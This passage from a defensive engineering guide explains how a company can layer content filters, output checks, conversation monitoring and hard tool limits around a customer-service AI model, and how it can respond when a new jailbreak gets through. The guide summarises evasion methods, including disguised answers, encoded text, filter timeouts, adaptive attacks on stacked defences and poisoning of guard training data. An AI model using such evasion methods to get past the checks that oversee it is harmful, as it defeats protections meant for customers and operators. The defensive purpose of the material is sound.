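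A company that tries this can check the ranking without reading any customer's text. It mixes held-out variants and harmless twins into the messages that the evaluator scores, then checks whether the filter's known mistakes rank near the doubtful end. If they don't, the ranking is unlikely to reveal the mistakes the filter makes on similar customer messages.

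## How to combine a vendor's filter with your own checks

Testing usually finds some kinds of attack that the vendor's filter misses. The company can't retrain the filter, but it can add its own checks. The checks it needs depend on what the application can do and how much harm a missed attack would cause.

If the shop's assistant only answers questions, a missed attack produces bad text, which mostly damages the shop's reputation. If the assistant can also issue refunds and look up orders, a missed attack can cost money or reveal another customer's address.

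Every added check blocks some harmless messages. Suppose a new check stops 100 more harmful attempts a day and wrongly blocks 1,000 ordinary messages. Running costs aside, the check is worth adding only if one missed attempt harms the company more than ten wrongly blocked messages do. That is probably true of a fraudulent $200 refund but may not be true of a rude reply.

| Added check | Cause of misses it addresses | What it leaves open |
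| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules for the application | Harms outside the vendor's categories; text the filter can't decode | Requests disguised as normal business |
| Second filter of a different design | Gaps in the first filter's training data; reliance on wording | Attacks that both filters miss |
| Check on the reply | Disguised prompts that lead to a plain answer | Actions the model takes before it replies |
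| Check on the conversation | Harm spread over several messages | Harm spread over several accounts |
| Limits on tools and data | Any of these causes, if the harm needs a tool or private data | Harmful text |

### Rules for one application

A vendor has to write harm categories that suit thousands of customers, but the shop's assistant only needs to discuss products, orders and returns, so it can refuse everything else. This rule covers harms that the vendor left out, such as theft, which Microsoft's filter omits. It can also stop a new attack without identifying it as one, because a role-play about shoplifting isn't a question about an order. A general-purpose assistant has to discuss many subjects, so its developer can't use this rule.

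Some rules don't require a model. The application can limit message length or ask the customer to rephrase text that appears to be encoded. These rules are permanent, unlike the emergency rules a company writes while waiting for a vendor's update.

Rules work best on the cases their developers had in mind. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested 174 pattern-matching rules on actions proposed by AI agents, such as deleting a database. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in two collections that the developers had used to tune or patch the rules. They missed 53% in a third collection, on subjects the rules didn't cover.

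### How often two filters both miss

If either of two filters can block a message, an attack gets through only when both miss it. With miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation of ρ between the misses,

combined miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose the first filter misses 40% of attacks and the second misses 30%. If their errors are independent, 12% of attacks get past both. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, about 23% do. At worst, the first filter misses everything the second one misses, so it adds nothing and 30% of attacks get past both. The correlation is then 0.80, the highest possible for these two miss rates.

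A harmless message has to pass both filters, so using them together can produce more false positives than using either alone. If one filter flags 1% of harmless messages and the other flags 2%, together they flag between 2% (if the second flags every harmless message the first does) and 3% (if they never flag the same one).

Two filters can miss the same attacks even if they have nothing in common, because some attacks are harder to detect. Suppose half of all attacks are hard, and each filter misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, or 40% overall. If their errors are independent within each group, both filters will miss 1% of the easy attacks and 49% of the hard ones. That is 25% of all attacks, not the 16% you would get by multiplying the overall rates. A new type of attack may well be hard for both filters to detect.

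Yang's results show that the choice of second filter can matter. Two general-purpose models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but both missed 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. The pattern-matching rules missed slightly more than either judge (13.4%), but the rules and one of the judges both missed just 1.3%, close to the prediction for independent errors.

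Using judges from different vendors barely reduced the overlap. Guard models can overlap too. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, a 2026 audit, found that Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge gave verdicts more similar to each other's than to Llama Guard's, so a buyer can't assume that two brands will fail on different attacks.

A filter's accuracy on its own is also a poor guide to what it adds to other checks. Yang extended the rules with a set for cloud services, which cut their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when Yang counted only outright blocks as catches. But when either version of the rules was combined with any three of the four judges, the extended version caught nothing more than the original. The extra rules mostly caught actions that the judges already caught.

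These figures come from agents' actions, not jailbreaks, and nobody adapted the actions to evade the checks. On another team's collection, where all the checks did badly, the rules and judges overlapped considerably more. Mixing designs could plausibly help with moderation filters too, but a company needs to measure the benefit on its own attacks.

### Measuring the overlap

The tester runs filters A and B on the same attacks and counts how many both catch, only A catches, only B catches, and both miss. In an invented test of 400 attacks, filter A misses 160 and filter B misses 120.

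| | B flags | B misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A flags | 213 | 27 |
| A misses | 67 | 93 |

Both filters miss 93 attacks, or 23%. With 400 independent attacks, the margin of error is about four points either way. To calculate the correlation, the tester subtracts the rate expected from independent errors and divides by the square root in the formula:

ρ = (0.2325 − 0.12) / 0.2245 = 0.50

The second row is the most useful for a company that already has filter A. B catches 70% of all the attacks but only 42% of those that A misses (67 of 160). The tester should make the same table for each type of attack, and another for harmless messages to find the combined false-positive rate.

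Running the attacks without any filter is also useful because it shows which ones the model already refuses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that one detector blocked 64% of the attack prompts sent to a Llama 2 model but hardly changed how many succeeded, because the model would have refused nearly all of the blocked prompts anyway.

Even a careful table can understate how often an attacker who adapts will succeed. Alotaibi and Ahmed put up to seven defences around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and searched for prompts that got past them. They predicted from attacks on each defence separately that six of them combined would let 47% of harmful requests succeed, but 57% succeeded when they attacked the combination directly. The combination still did better than the best of the six alone, which let 65% succeed, but none of the four pairs they tested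 did better than its stronger defence alone.

Combining the defences also increased refusals of harmless prompts. When the seven defences were tested separately, 60% of the harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them, but when they ran together they refused 83%. Two of the seven change the model's instructions or the prompt instead of just blocking, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. Filters that only block shouldn't interact this way. Most of the defences also did almost nothing against the main attack, so the result for pairs is weak evidence about combining two good filters. The seventh defence, a guard model left out of the combination of six, was much stronger. It let through 3% of attempts using one attack method but 19% using another, so an overlap measured against one method may not hold for another.

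### Checking the reply together with the prompt

Checking the model's replies helps against disguised prompts, but the check is less independent if it uses the same filter as the prompt check. For example, Xin and colleagues' results for OpenAI's filter against one attack on Mistral-7B imply a correlation of about 0.4 between its misses on prompts and on replies. The misses might overlap less if a differently designed filter checked the replies.

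An output filter that checks only the reply can miss an answer whose meaning depends on the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers at Anthropic got past the company's earlier classifiers by making the model disguise its answers. The new version checks the reply together with the prompt while the model is still writing. Testers found two serious jailbreaks in 226,000 queries against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the earlier system. The new rate is about half the old one, but with only two cases the difference could easily be luck. The two systems also protected different models, although the researchers doubt that this mattered much.

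Reading the prompt and reply together made Anthropic's checks about 50% more expensive at first. A company can do the same by having a general-purpose model judge both texts, but the prompt may contain instructions meant to manipulate that model.

### Checking the whole conversation

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, measured how early detectors noticed attacks spread over several messages:

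lead = number of the message at which the model complies − number of the message at which the detector raises an alarm

On three collections of attacks, five guard systems that judged each message separately raised the alarm an average of 0.07 to 0.89 messages after the model had given harmful help. SafeDream, the researchers' own detector, raised it 1.06 to 1.20 messages before the model did so.

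The comparison is somewhat unfair to the guards. WildGuard, for example, was judging replies, so it had little chance of raising a correct alarm before a harmful reply existed. A lead of zero can also be enough if the application holds each reply until the filter has checked it.

SafeDream adds up weak signs of risk over the conversation. It turns the risk score r of each message into log-odds, Λ = ln(r / (1 − r)), and updates a running total G:

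G after this message = max(0, G before it + Λ − κ)

Here κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations, so the total stays near zero in an ordinary chat. Suppose κ is −3, a risk of about 5%, and the alarm threshold is 6. Four messages with risk scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 raise the total to 1.6, 3.8, 6.4 and 9.4. The third message triggers the alarm, although a filter with a threshold of 0.6 would have allowed all four.

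If the total is high but below the threshold, SafeDream simulates eight continuations of the conversation from attackers' messages and eight from harmless ones. If the attacks would raise the total far more, it flags the conversation before the total reaches the threshold. On the main collection, removing the simulation cut the lead from 1.11 messages to 0.53. Keeping the simulation but removing the running total increased the lead to 1.49, but also raised the false positive rate from 7.9% to 13.8%.

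The lead depends on when a model counts as having complied. Yan and colleagues used the first reply that at least two of three classifiers labeled harmful. If one classifier is enough, SafeDream's average lead on the main collection falls to −1.53, so its alarm also comes too late. It still does better than the other systems by that measure.

A false-positive rate of 7.9% would also be too high for the shop, even though ordinary chats should be easier to classify than the test's harmless chats, which covered the same topics as the attacks. Most companies couldn't install SafeDream because it reads the internal activations of the model it protects. The researchers also tested it on only one model, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

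Any company whose filter returns scores can still keep a running total for each conversation. This may work less well than SafeDream, because a total of near-zero scores stays near zero. The alternative is to give a judge the whole conversation. If the judge rereads everything after each message, a conversation of n messages costs as much as checking

n(n + 1) / 2

single messages of the same length. For 20 messages, that is 210. Checking only after every fifth message reduces it to 50, but the attacker may get up to four more replies before the next check.

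### Limits that hold whatever the text says

All the checks so far can fail because they have to interpret text, which a refund limit in ordinary program code doesn't need to do. The shop can restrict its refund tool to the signed-in customer's orders, cap its payments at $50 a day per account, and have it send anything above that to an employee. The cap holds even if a jailbreak gets past every filter.

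These limits have to be enforced in the tool or the database, because a jailbreak may override a $50 limit that is only written in the model's instructions. The application can also protect data by withholding it from the model, which can't reveal an address it never received.

Yang lists several research designs for enforcing such limits in agents. Progent sets permissions for each tool and for the values the model may pass to it. FIDES tracks which data came from untrusted sources and applies fixed rules to what an agent may do with it. CaMeL restricts the agent's program and checks permissions before every tool call. CaMeL takes more work to fit into an existing product than a simple cap on refunds.

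Limits on an assistant's tools are the best protection against prompt injection that tries to trigger an action, and they still work when an attacker invents a new wording. They don't prevent replies that are harmful in themselves, such as instructions for shoplifting, which an assistant can give without any tools.

### Parallel checks and cascades

In a parallel arrangement, every filter checks every text at the same time, and any of them can block it. The user waits for the slowest filter and the company pays for all of them. In a cascade, a cheap filter checks everything and sends only suspicious texts to a more expensive one, which decides. If the filters cost c₁ and c₂ per text and a share e goes on to the second,

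cost per text = c₁ + e × c₂

Waibl and colleagues measured a cost of $0.086 per 1,000 replies for Qwen3Guard-8B and $0.95 for GPT-5.2. At those rates, checking one million replies with Qwen3Guard-8B costs about $86. Sending 5% of them on to GPT-5.2 adds about $48, for a total of about $134. Checking all of them with GPT-5.2 alone would cost $950.

The cascade is also faster on average. The guard took 0.13 seconds per reply and GPT-5.2 took 1.12 seconds, so 95% of users would wait 0.13 seconds and the rest about 1.25. But the two models detected almost the same share of plain harmful replies, 95.8% and 95.4%. The second stage is worth paying for only if the larger model does better on the cases the company escalates, such as disguised answers or fine points of its policy.

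A cascade produces fewer false positives but misses more attacks, because both stages have to flag a text. The two filters from the earlier example, with miss rates of 40% and 30%, give very different results in the two arrangements.

| Correlation between misses | Missed if either filter can block | Missed if the second must confirm the first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 47% |
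| 0.80 | 30% | 40% |

The first stage of a cascade needs a low threshold because the second stage can correct a false alarm but never sees a missed item. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives an example in which the two stages make independent errors. The first stage detects 90% of harmful items with a 30% false positive rate, and the second detects 85% with a 10% rate. Together they detect 76.5% with a 3% rate. If 5% of all items are harmful, precision rises from 14% with the first stage alone to 57% with both. The gain disappears if the second stage repeats the first one's mistakes, and *Agentic Security* warns that two prompts to the same model don't make a real cascade.

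Anthropic sets a low threshold for its first classifier. In one version of its system, about 10% of traffic went on to the second classifier. The first classifier cost about a third as much per exchange as the second but accounted for roughly 77% of the total cost, because it checked every exchange.

A cascade can also use two thresholds. The cheap filter allows texts with very low scores, blocks those with very high ones, and sends only the uncertain ones to the second stage. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on requests for help with cyberattacks. The first stage was a probe, a small classifier that reads the protected model's activations, and the second was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade called Gemini for fewer than 10% of prompts. It made fewer errors than Gemini alone, although the error margins were wide,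 and cost about a fiftieth as much. The cascade didn't solve the problem of attackers who adapt.

The cost depends on the width of the uncertain range. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) shows that a wider range misses fewer attacks but escalates more messages, and that the right width depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, a margin of 0.05 escalates scores between 0.10 and 0.20, while a margin of 0.15 escalates scores between 0 and 0.30, which may be most messages in ordinary traffic.

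### Finding what the first stage misses

An attack that scores low in the first stage never reaches the second. A new type of attack may score low, so improving the second stage won't help catch it. To catch such attacks, the company has to send some of the low-scoring texts to the second stage too.

Random sampling does this cheaply. If the first stage misses k harmful replies and the company samples a share s of everything it allowed, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

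1 − (1 − s)^k

With a 1% sample, an attack has to get through about 300 times before there is a 95% chance that the sample includes it, compared with about 60 times for a 5% sample. Sampling is therefore a good way to notice an attack that has spread, but not one that a single person has used twice. The larger model also has to recognise the harm in the replies it checks. At GPT-5.2's price, checking a 1% sample of a million replies costs less than $10.

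An output check independent of the input cascade gives the company another chance to stop the first attempt. It should run on every reply, including replies to prompts that the input filter classified as safe. If the application checks only replies to suspicious prompts, a harmful prompt wrongly classified as safe at the first stage also avoids the output check.

### Streaming, timeouts and outages

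An application that streams replies can hold back the most recent part until a filter has checked it, as Microsoft's gateway does. If the model writes 50 tokens a second and the application holds back 100, the first words appear about two seconds late, plus the time for the check. A shorter buffer shows text sooner but gives the filter less context before the text appears. The application also needs a way to replace a partly shown reply with a clear message when the filter stops it.

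Filters sometimes respond late or not at all. The company has to choose in advance whether a failed check blocks the message (failing closed) or lets it through (failing open). If it fails open, anyone who can make the filter time out can bypass it. *HydroJEV* (2026), a system for detecting attacks on water networks, sensibly sends a case to the second stage of its cascade whenever the first check fails, rather than treating the failure as a harmless result.

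Failing closed also blocks harmless messages. If 1% of calls to the filter exceed the time limit, the application blocks 1% of messages for that reason alone, which can double the false-positive rate. Retrying once helps with brief faults but less with an overloaded service.

A chain of services also fails more often than a single service. If each service works 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, one service is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and an application that needs three of them is down for about 130 minutes.

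If the vendor's filter goes down, the shop can keep its assistant running by switching to a small guard model on its own servers, turning off refunds and answering only from prepared texts. An assistant for medical or security questions might have to stop altogether.

*Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026), podcast notes from AI in Testing Daily, recommends deliberately causing a timeout and a server error before launch, then confirming that the application stops safely and records the failure. The notes also warn of routes that skip the filter, such as a background task that calls the model directly. The simplest remedy is to give the model's access key only to the gateway that runs the filters. Testers can then try to reach the model from every other part of the application and confirm that each attempt fails. They should test tool calls separately, since a filter that reads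 only messages may not check them.

### Appeals and human review

More checks mean more wrongly blocked customers, who need a way to reach a person. Staff can't review every flagged message. If filters flag 10,000 messages a day and each review takes two minutes, reviewing them all would take about 42 full-time staff. If 5% of the blocked customers appeal, two or three people can review the appeals.

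The message to a blocked customer should offer an appeal without showing the filter's score or the rule that matched, because an attacker could use either to adjust the next attempt. The reviewer should see the prompt, the reply if there was one, and which check blocked it. Successful appeals help the company find rules that are too broad, but as Karne's experiments showed, they shouldn't go straight into a filter's training data as safe examples.

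Some companies also send doubtful cases to staff before the application acts. In Yang's study, one judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if every request for human review counted as a catch, and 9.8% if none did. The lower figure applies only to a company that has reviewers and makes the agent wait for them. When no reviewer is available, such as at night, the application should block any action the judge refers for review.

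### One well-tuned service or several

A single service is easier to run because the company has one set of thresholds to tune, one contract and one supplier to call when something breaks. Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) argue in *Protect* that chains of separate checks cause delays and reliability problems. They work for a company that makes an all-in-one filter, but their point is sound.

Using several services can keep an application protected when one vendor's filter has a blind spot or is slow to update. This helps most against new attacks, because a second vendor may have seen the attack earlier. The benefit is smaller if both products are similar guard models trained on the same public datasets.

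A fair comparison between one filter and two holds both options to the same false-positive rate. Suppose a filter detects 70% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 60% at 0.5%. The company can use it alone at the 1% setting, or combine it with an equally good filter from another vendor, with both at the 0.5% setting. If the pair flags whatever either filter flags, its false-positive rate is also at most 1%.

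| Correlation between misses | Attacks detected by the pair | Attacks detected by one filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 84% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 77% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 70% |
| 0.7 | 67% | 70% |

The pair is no longer better once the correlation reaches about 0.58. At 0.5, a little above the overlap between the two judges in Yang's study, the second contract adds only two percentage points.

If a shop's assistant only answers questions, one vendor's filter on prompts and replies and a topic rule are probably enough. If the assistant can spend money or read private records, the shop should restrict those abilities before paying for a second filter. A second filter makes more sense when the assistant is general-purpose, so no topic rule applies, or when even one harmful answer could do serious damage.

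Before signing the second contract, the company can run the new filter for a few weeks without letting it block anything. The company can then count the confirmed attacks that only the new filter flagged and the ordinary customers it would have blocked.

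## What to do before the vendor updates its filter

A company that finds a new attack getting past its vendor's filter may wait days or months for an update. Until then, it can contain the attack with temporary measures and remove them once the update works. Microsoft's guidance in *Custom categories (rapid)* divides the response to such incidents into identifying, analysing, containing, eradicating and recovering.

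### What to log and which signals to watch

Investigators need logs that connect each prompt to what happened afterwards. For every message, the application should record:

- the time, the conversation and a pseudonym for the account
- the versions of the filter and the model, and the settings in force
- each check's score and verdict, including checks that timed out
- whether the user saw the reply, and which tools the model called
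- any temporary rule that matched

The message text is the most useful thing to keep, but also the most sensitive. Where privacy rules forbid storing it, the company may be able to keep a summary or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning and can be used to find similar messages). Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *GuardrailAgent*, a jailbreak filter that learns from attacks it missed.

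The clearest sign of an unfamiliar attack is that the output filter flags a reply to a prompt the input filter scored near zero. Other signs are many accounts using the same odd framing for different requests, one user rewording a request until the refusals stop, and a sudden rise in refunds or other tool calls. Customers and staff also notice attacks that no filter flags.

A detector can look for unfamiliar messages. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, measured how far each prompt was from the safe and unsafe prompts in their filter's training data, and flagged the most distant. This caught 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreaks, with 96.8% precision. But about half the test prompts were attacks, and judging by these figures, the detector also flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary ones. At that rate, a service with 40,000 ordinary messages a day would get 1,400 false alarms daily. The researchers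 also trained the detector on 17,176 other jailbreaks, so the test attacks may not have been very unfamiliar. Grouping similar messages before alerting staff, as Sangfor does, would reduce the number of alerts.

### Confirming the attack and judging exposure

Some apparent attacks are faults in the application. The filter may have timed out, or somebody may have changed a threshold. Staff should resend the missed message to the filter alone, from a test account with the live settings. If the filter now flags it, they should check the application before blaming the vendor.

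If the filter misses the message again, staff can send the same request in plain words. If the filter flags the plain version, it missed the original because of a new disguise, and the company needs examples of that disguise. If it misses both, it probably has no category for the harm, and the company has to decide what it wants to block. Active monitoring automates a related test by putting other requests in the same disguise.

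Staff then search the logs for similar messages and count the accounts, harmful replies and tool actions involved. These counts are minimums, because the search finds only messages that resemble the known examples. If the attack moves money or exposes private data, the company should restrict the affected tool before it finishes counting.

### What a few examples can teach a filter

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes stopping whole classes of jailbreak soon after they appear, instead of building a filter that resists every attack from the start. A language model takes one successful attack and writes variants of it for other harmful requests. The defence then trains on these variants and on ordinary harmless prompts.

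The researchers tested six types of attack: automated rewriting, requests nested in routine tasks, instructions to add a warning instead of refusing, long series of examples in which a model complies, gradual escalation over several messages, and encoded text. For each type, they made about 1,000 attempts to create a variant. They then tested new attacks of the same type, as well as altered versions, such as text in a different code. The attacks targeted three language models, each with Llama Guard 2 checking the prompts.

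The study compared five defences:

- fine-tuning the guard model on the variants
- pattern rules that a language model wrote from the variants
- a small classifier that works on embeddings
- adding the five most similar known attacks to the guard model's instructions
- adding a protective instruction to the user's prompt

With one example of each attack type, fine-tuning cut the success rate of new attacks of the same types more than 240-fold, and that of the altered attacks more than 15-fold. Pattern rules also cut the success rate of the same types more than 15-fold, but were much less effective against the altered attacks. The language model had written the rules to match particular examples. New attacks of the same type often share those examples' wording or format, but the altered attacks changed these features, so a rule that recognises one code, for instance, may not match another.

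The variants account for much of the benefit. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the guard on repeated copies of the original examples instead, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, counting both same-type and altered attacks. With the variants, 1.3% did. However, some variants were faulty. One was a harmless request for help building a neighbourhood warning device, which would have been labelled as an attack in the training data.

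All five defences increased refusals of harmless requests, though fine-tuning added very few. That small increase is less reassuring than it sounds, because the harmless test requests came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that also supplied harmless training examples. None of the test requests were disguised the way attacks are, so the test could easily miss a guard that had learned to block any request disguised that way.

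The method depends on somebody recognising a successful attack after the model has replied. In the study, a Llama 3 model classified the replies, and the researchers treated its labels as correct. A company whose output filter misses the harm may never get the first example. Even when it does, the first attackers have already received their answers. Peng and colleagues therefore consider rapid response less suitable where a single reply can do serious damage.

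### Later versions of the method

Rapid Response starts after an attack appears. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead used an automated attacker to find disguises that fooled their guard model, then trained the guard on them. They started from Qwen3Guard-8B and ran 20 rounds. Each round used 500 examples, of which 50 were harmful and 450 were harmless. Half of the harmless examples were disguised.

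Training the guard and attacker together raised average detection on nine collections of harmful prompts from 84.7% to 95.0%. Training the guard on a fixed set of attacks from the final attacker reached 89.6%, so almost half the gain didn't require training the two together. Later guards generally kept their resistance to earlier attacks. The success rate of attack families left out of training fell from 54% at the first saved stage to 26% at the last. That is a large improvement, but about a quarter still got through, even though nobody had adapted them to the guard.

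Training on disguised harmless examples also made the guard block fewer harmless requests, as Karne's experiments would suggest. The final guard allowed 80% of a collection of harmless requests about sensitive topics. It allowed 59% when trained without the disguised harmless examples and 25% when trained without any harmless examples.

GuardrailAgent can learn without retraining a model. It compares each prompt with stored jailbreaks, then with summaries of published attack methods. If the input check misses a prompt but the output check flags the reply, the prompt becomes a candidate for storage. Starting with no stored knowledge, the system raised its input detection rate from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts.

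The system learned fastest from attacks built on fixed templates and did much worse on automated rewriting, which varies the wording more. It also relies on a weak output check for feedback. With a full store, the input check missed 13.7% of the attacks that had produced harmful replies, and the output check caught only 15.9% of those misses. The attacks the input check missed were probably the harder ones, but the system can't learn from the 84% of them that the output check also missed unless someone finds them.

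The full system wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, mostly because they resembled stored prompts. A request for a one-day tour of Rome matched an entry from a public jailbreak collection, and the published excerpt of that entry asks only for a travel plan. Anyone who builds such a store should read its entries before using them to block customers.

Chang and colleagues also measured delays of 6.8 seconds for the input check and 3.6 seconds for the output check, which together cost about $0.009 per message. Most chat assistants can't make users wait that long. A company could still run a similar system on a sample of completed conversations to find examples for a faster check.

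### Choosing a temporary measure

Customers of a hosted filter usually have five quick options. The times below are rough and leave out approval by managers.

| Measure | Time to start | Attacks it reaches | Harm to ordinary users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern rule | Minutes | Copies that keep the wording or format | Small if the rule is narrow |
| Similarity check | About an hour if the tool exists | Close rewordings of known examples | Blocks harmless messages in the same style |
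| Changed judge policy | An hour or more, with testing | New wordings and new harms that the judge can understand | May change verdicts on unrelated messages |
| Stricter threshold | Minutes | Attacks that score just below the old threshold | More false alarms on every subject |
| Disabled feature | Minutes | Every attack that needs the feature, including unseen ones | Everyone loses the feature |

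Microsoft sells both blocklists and rapid custom categories. Its *Custom categories* explains that the blocklists match only exact text, while the rapid categories compare meaning. The customer defines the incident with a few examples, according to *Use the custom categories (rapid) API (preview)*, but the feature is available only in some regions. *Announcing Custom Categories in Azure AI Content Safety* gives a deployment time of about an hour for text. The standard version needs at least 50 examples and can take up to 24 hours, according to Microsoft.

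A similarity check can withstand some rewording. Chang and colleagues had a model replace words in 1,440 jailbreaks with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds each. Only 232 fell below the similarity threshold, and 48 got past the whole input check.

Staff can tighten the filter's threshold with one click, but they should first check how the filter scores the attack. A new jailbreak may score close to zero, in which case a threshold low enough to catch it would also flag much of the ordinary traffic.

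### An invented incident

Suppose the shop's assistant handles 40,000 messages a day and can refund up to $50 a day per account. At 9 a.m. on a Monday (hour 0), an alert shows that overnight the output filter flagged six replies to prompts the input filter had allowed, compared with the usual one. All six prompts use the same unfamiliar kind of role-play.

Within the first hour, staff have confirmed that the input filter misses all six prompts but flags the same requests when they are written in plain words. One conversation has led to a refund for goods that nobody returned. The shop immediately sends all refunds to employees for approval, which delays about 400 honest customers a day.

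By hour 3, a log search has found 180 similar messages, all from the past five days. Staff read them and find 150 attacks and 30 harmless stories. The model refused 60 of the attacks and gave harmful help in the other 90, including 20 improper refunds worth $900 in total. The output filter flagged only 14 of those 90 replies.

Staff use 50 attacks to prepare the temporary measures and the other 100 to test them, keeping near-copies in the same group. They also test each measure on 10,000 ordinary messages that the vendor's filter allows.

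| Measure | Attacks caught, out of 100 | Ordinary messages flagged, out of 10,000 | Expected false alarms per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern rule | 58 | 2 | 8 |
| Similarity check | 84 | 30 | 120 |
| Changed judge policy | 88 | 60 | 240 |
| Stricter threshold | 35 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Pattern rule and similarity check | 87 | 31 | 124 |

At the recent rate of 18 harmful replies a day, the shop can expect 216 if the vendor takes 12 days to update its filter. The pattern rule would prevent about 125 of them and flag 96 ordinary messages. Adding the similarity check would prevent another 63 but flag 1,392 more ordinary messages, or about 22 for each harmful reply prevented. The stricter threshold would flag about 250 ordinary messages for each harmful reply prevented.

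The shop turns on the pattern rule at hour 4 and the similarity check at hour 6. It accepts the extra false alarms because a customer who triggers only the similarity check is asked to rephrase, not refused. At hour 7, it restores automatic refunds for parcels the warehouse has scanned, leaving employees about 40 refunds a day to approve. The estimates assume that attackers don't change their wording, so staff keep reading a sample of new messages every day.

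### Reporting the attack and testing the update

At hour 8, the shop reports the attack through the vendor's private security contact. A public forum post would give the attack to more people. The report contains:

- 20 attacks with customers' details removed, and the verdict the shop expected for each
- the filter's scores, version, settings and region, with the time of each request
- several harmless stories in the same style
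- the number of accounts and harmful replies, and the refunds lost

The shop asks the vendor when a fix will reach its region. It also writes 200 new variants of the attack and 200 similar but harmless texts, which it saves for testing the fix and doesn't send to the vendor yet. The attacks in its logs are poor test items because the vendor's service has already received them.

On day 12, the vendor offers an updated version. The shop tests it on a test account with the temporary measures switched off, so that their catches aren't credited to the update. The new version flags 186 of the 200 variants (93%) and 6 of the 200 harmless twins (3%). The false-positive rate on ordinary messages rises from 1.0% to 1.1%.

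The shop also resends older attacks, including 100 encoded requests. The previous version caught 90 of them, but the update catches 71. Because the role-play attack is common in the shop's traffic and encoded attacks are rare, the shop adopts the update. It asks customers who send encoded text to rephrase and reports the new gap to the vendor.

Retraining a filter on new jailbreaks often makes it worse at classifying the original kinds of prompt. In the *AdaptiveGuard* experiments, Yang and colleagues retrained a filter in two ways, and both caught nearly all the new attacks. Changing all the model's weights left it with an F1 score of 80% on the original kinds of prompt, compared with 85% when they trained a small set of added weights. A company that trains its own filter should therefore keep the previous version ready.

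### Removing the temporary fix

After adopting the update, the shop sets the pattern rule and similarity check to log matches without acting on them. In one week, the two measures match 880 messages that the updated filter allows. Staff read these messages and find 12 attacks and 868 harmless messages. Together, the measures would interrupt about 72 harmless messages for every attack they stopped.

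The pattern rule accounts for eight of the attacks and only 56 of the harmless messages. The shop removes the similarity check, restores all automatic refunds, and turns the pattern rule back on for another 30 days. It adds the attacks and harmless stories to its tests for every future update.

Temporary blocking rules with no end date tend to stay because nobody wants to be responsible for removing them. If ten old rules each block a different 0.1% of harmless messages, together they block 1%, as many as the vendor's filter did before the update. Old rules can also hide the filter's misses from anyone who measures only the whole system. Each rule should have a named owner, a reason, an end date and a set of examples, and should switch off automatically on that date unless the owner renews it.

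Attackers can target the examples themselves. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses Rapid Response in its safeguards. It also found that poisoning 1% of the training data could make a guard flag up to 100% of targeted harmless requests or miss up to 96% of attacks. Web firewalls that learn from live traffic have a similar weakness, which *WAPP* (2026) addresses by filtering out untrusted traffic before learning from the rest.

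A company can apply the same principle to a similarity store or a guard model. Staff should read new examples before adding them, limit how many can come from one account, and check the model-written variants too. They should then test the filter on harmless messages from each main subject and format, because the overall false-positive rate can look normal even when the filter blocks nearly every question about one product.
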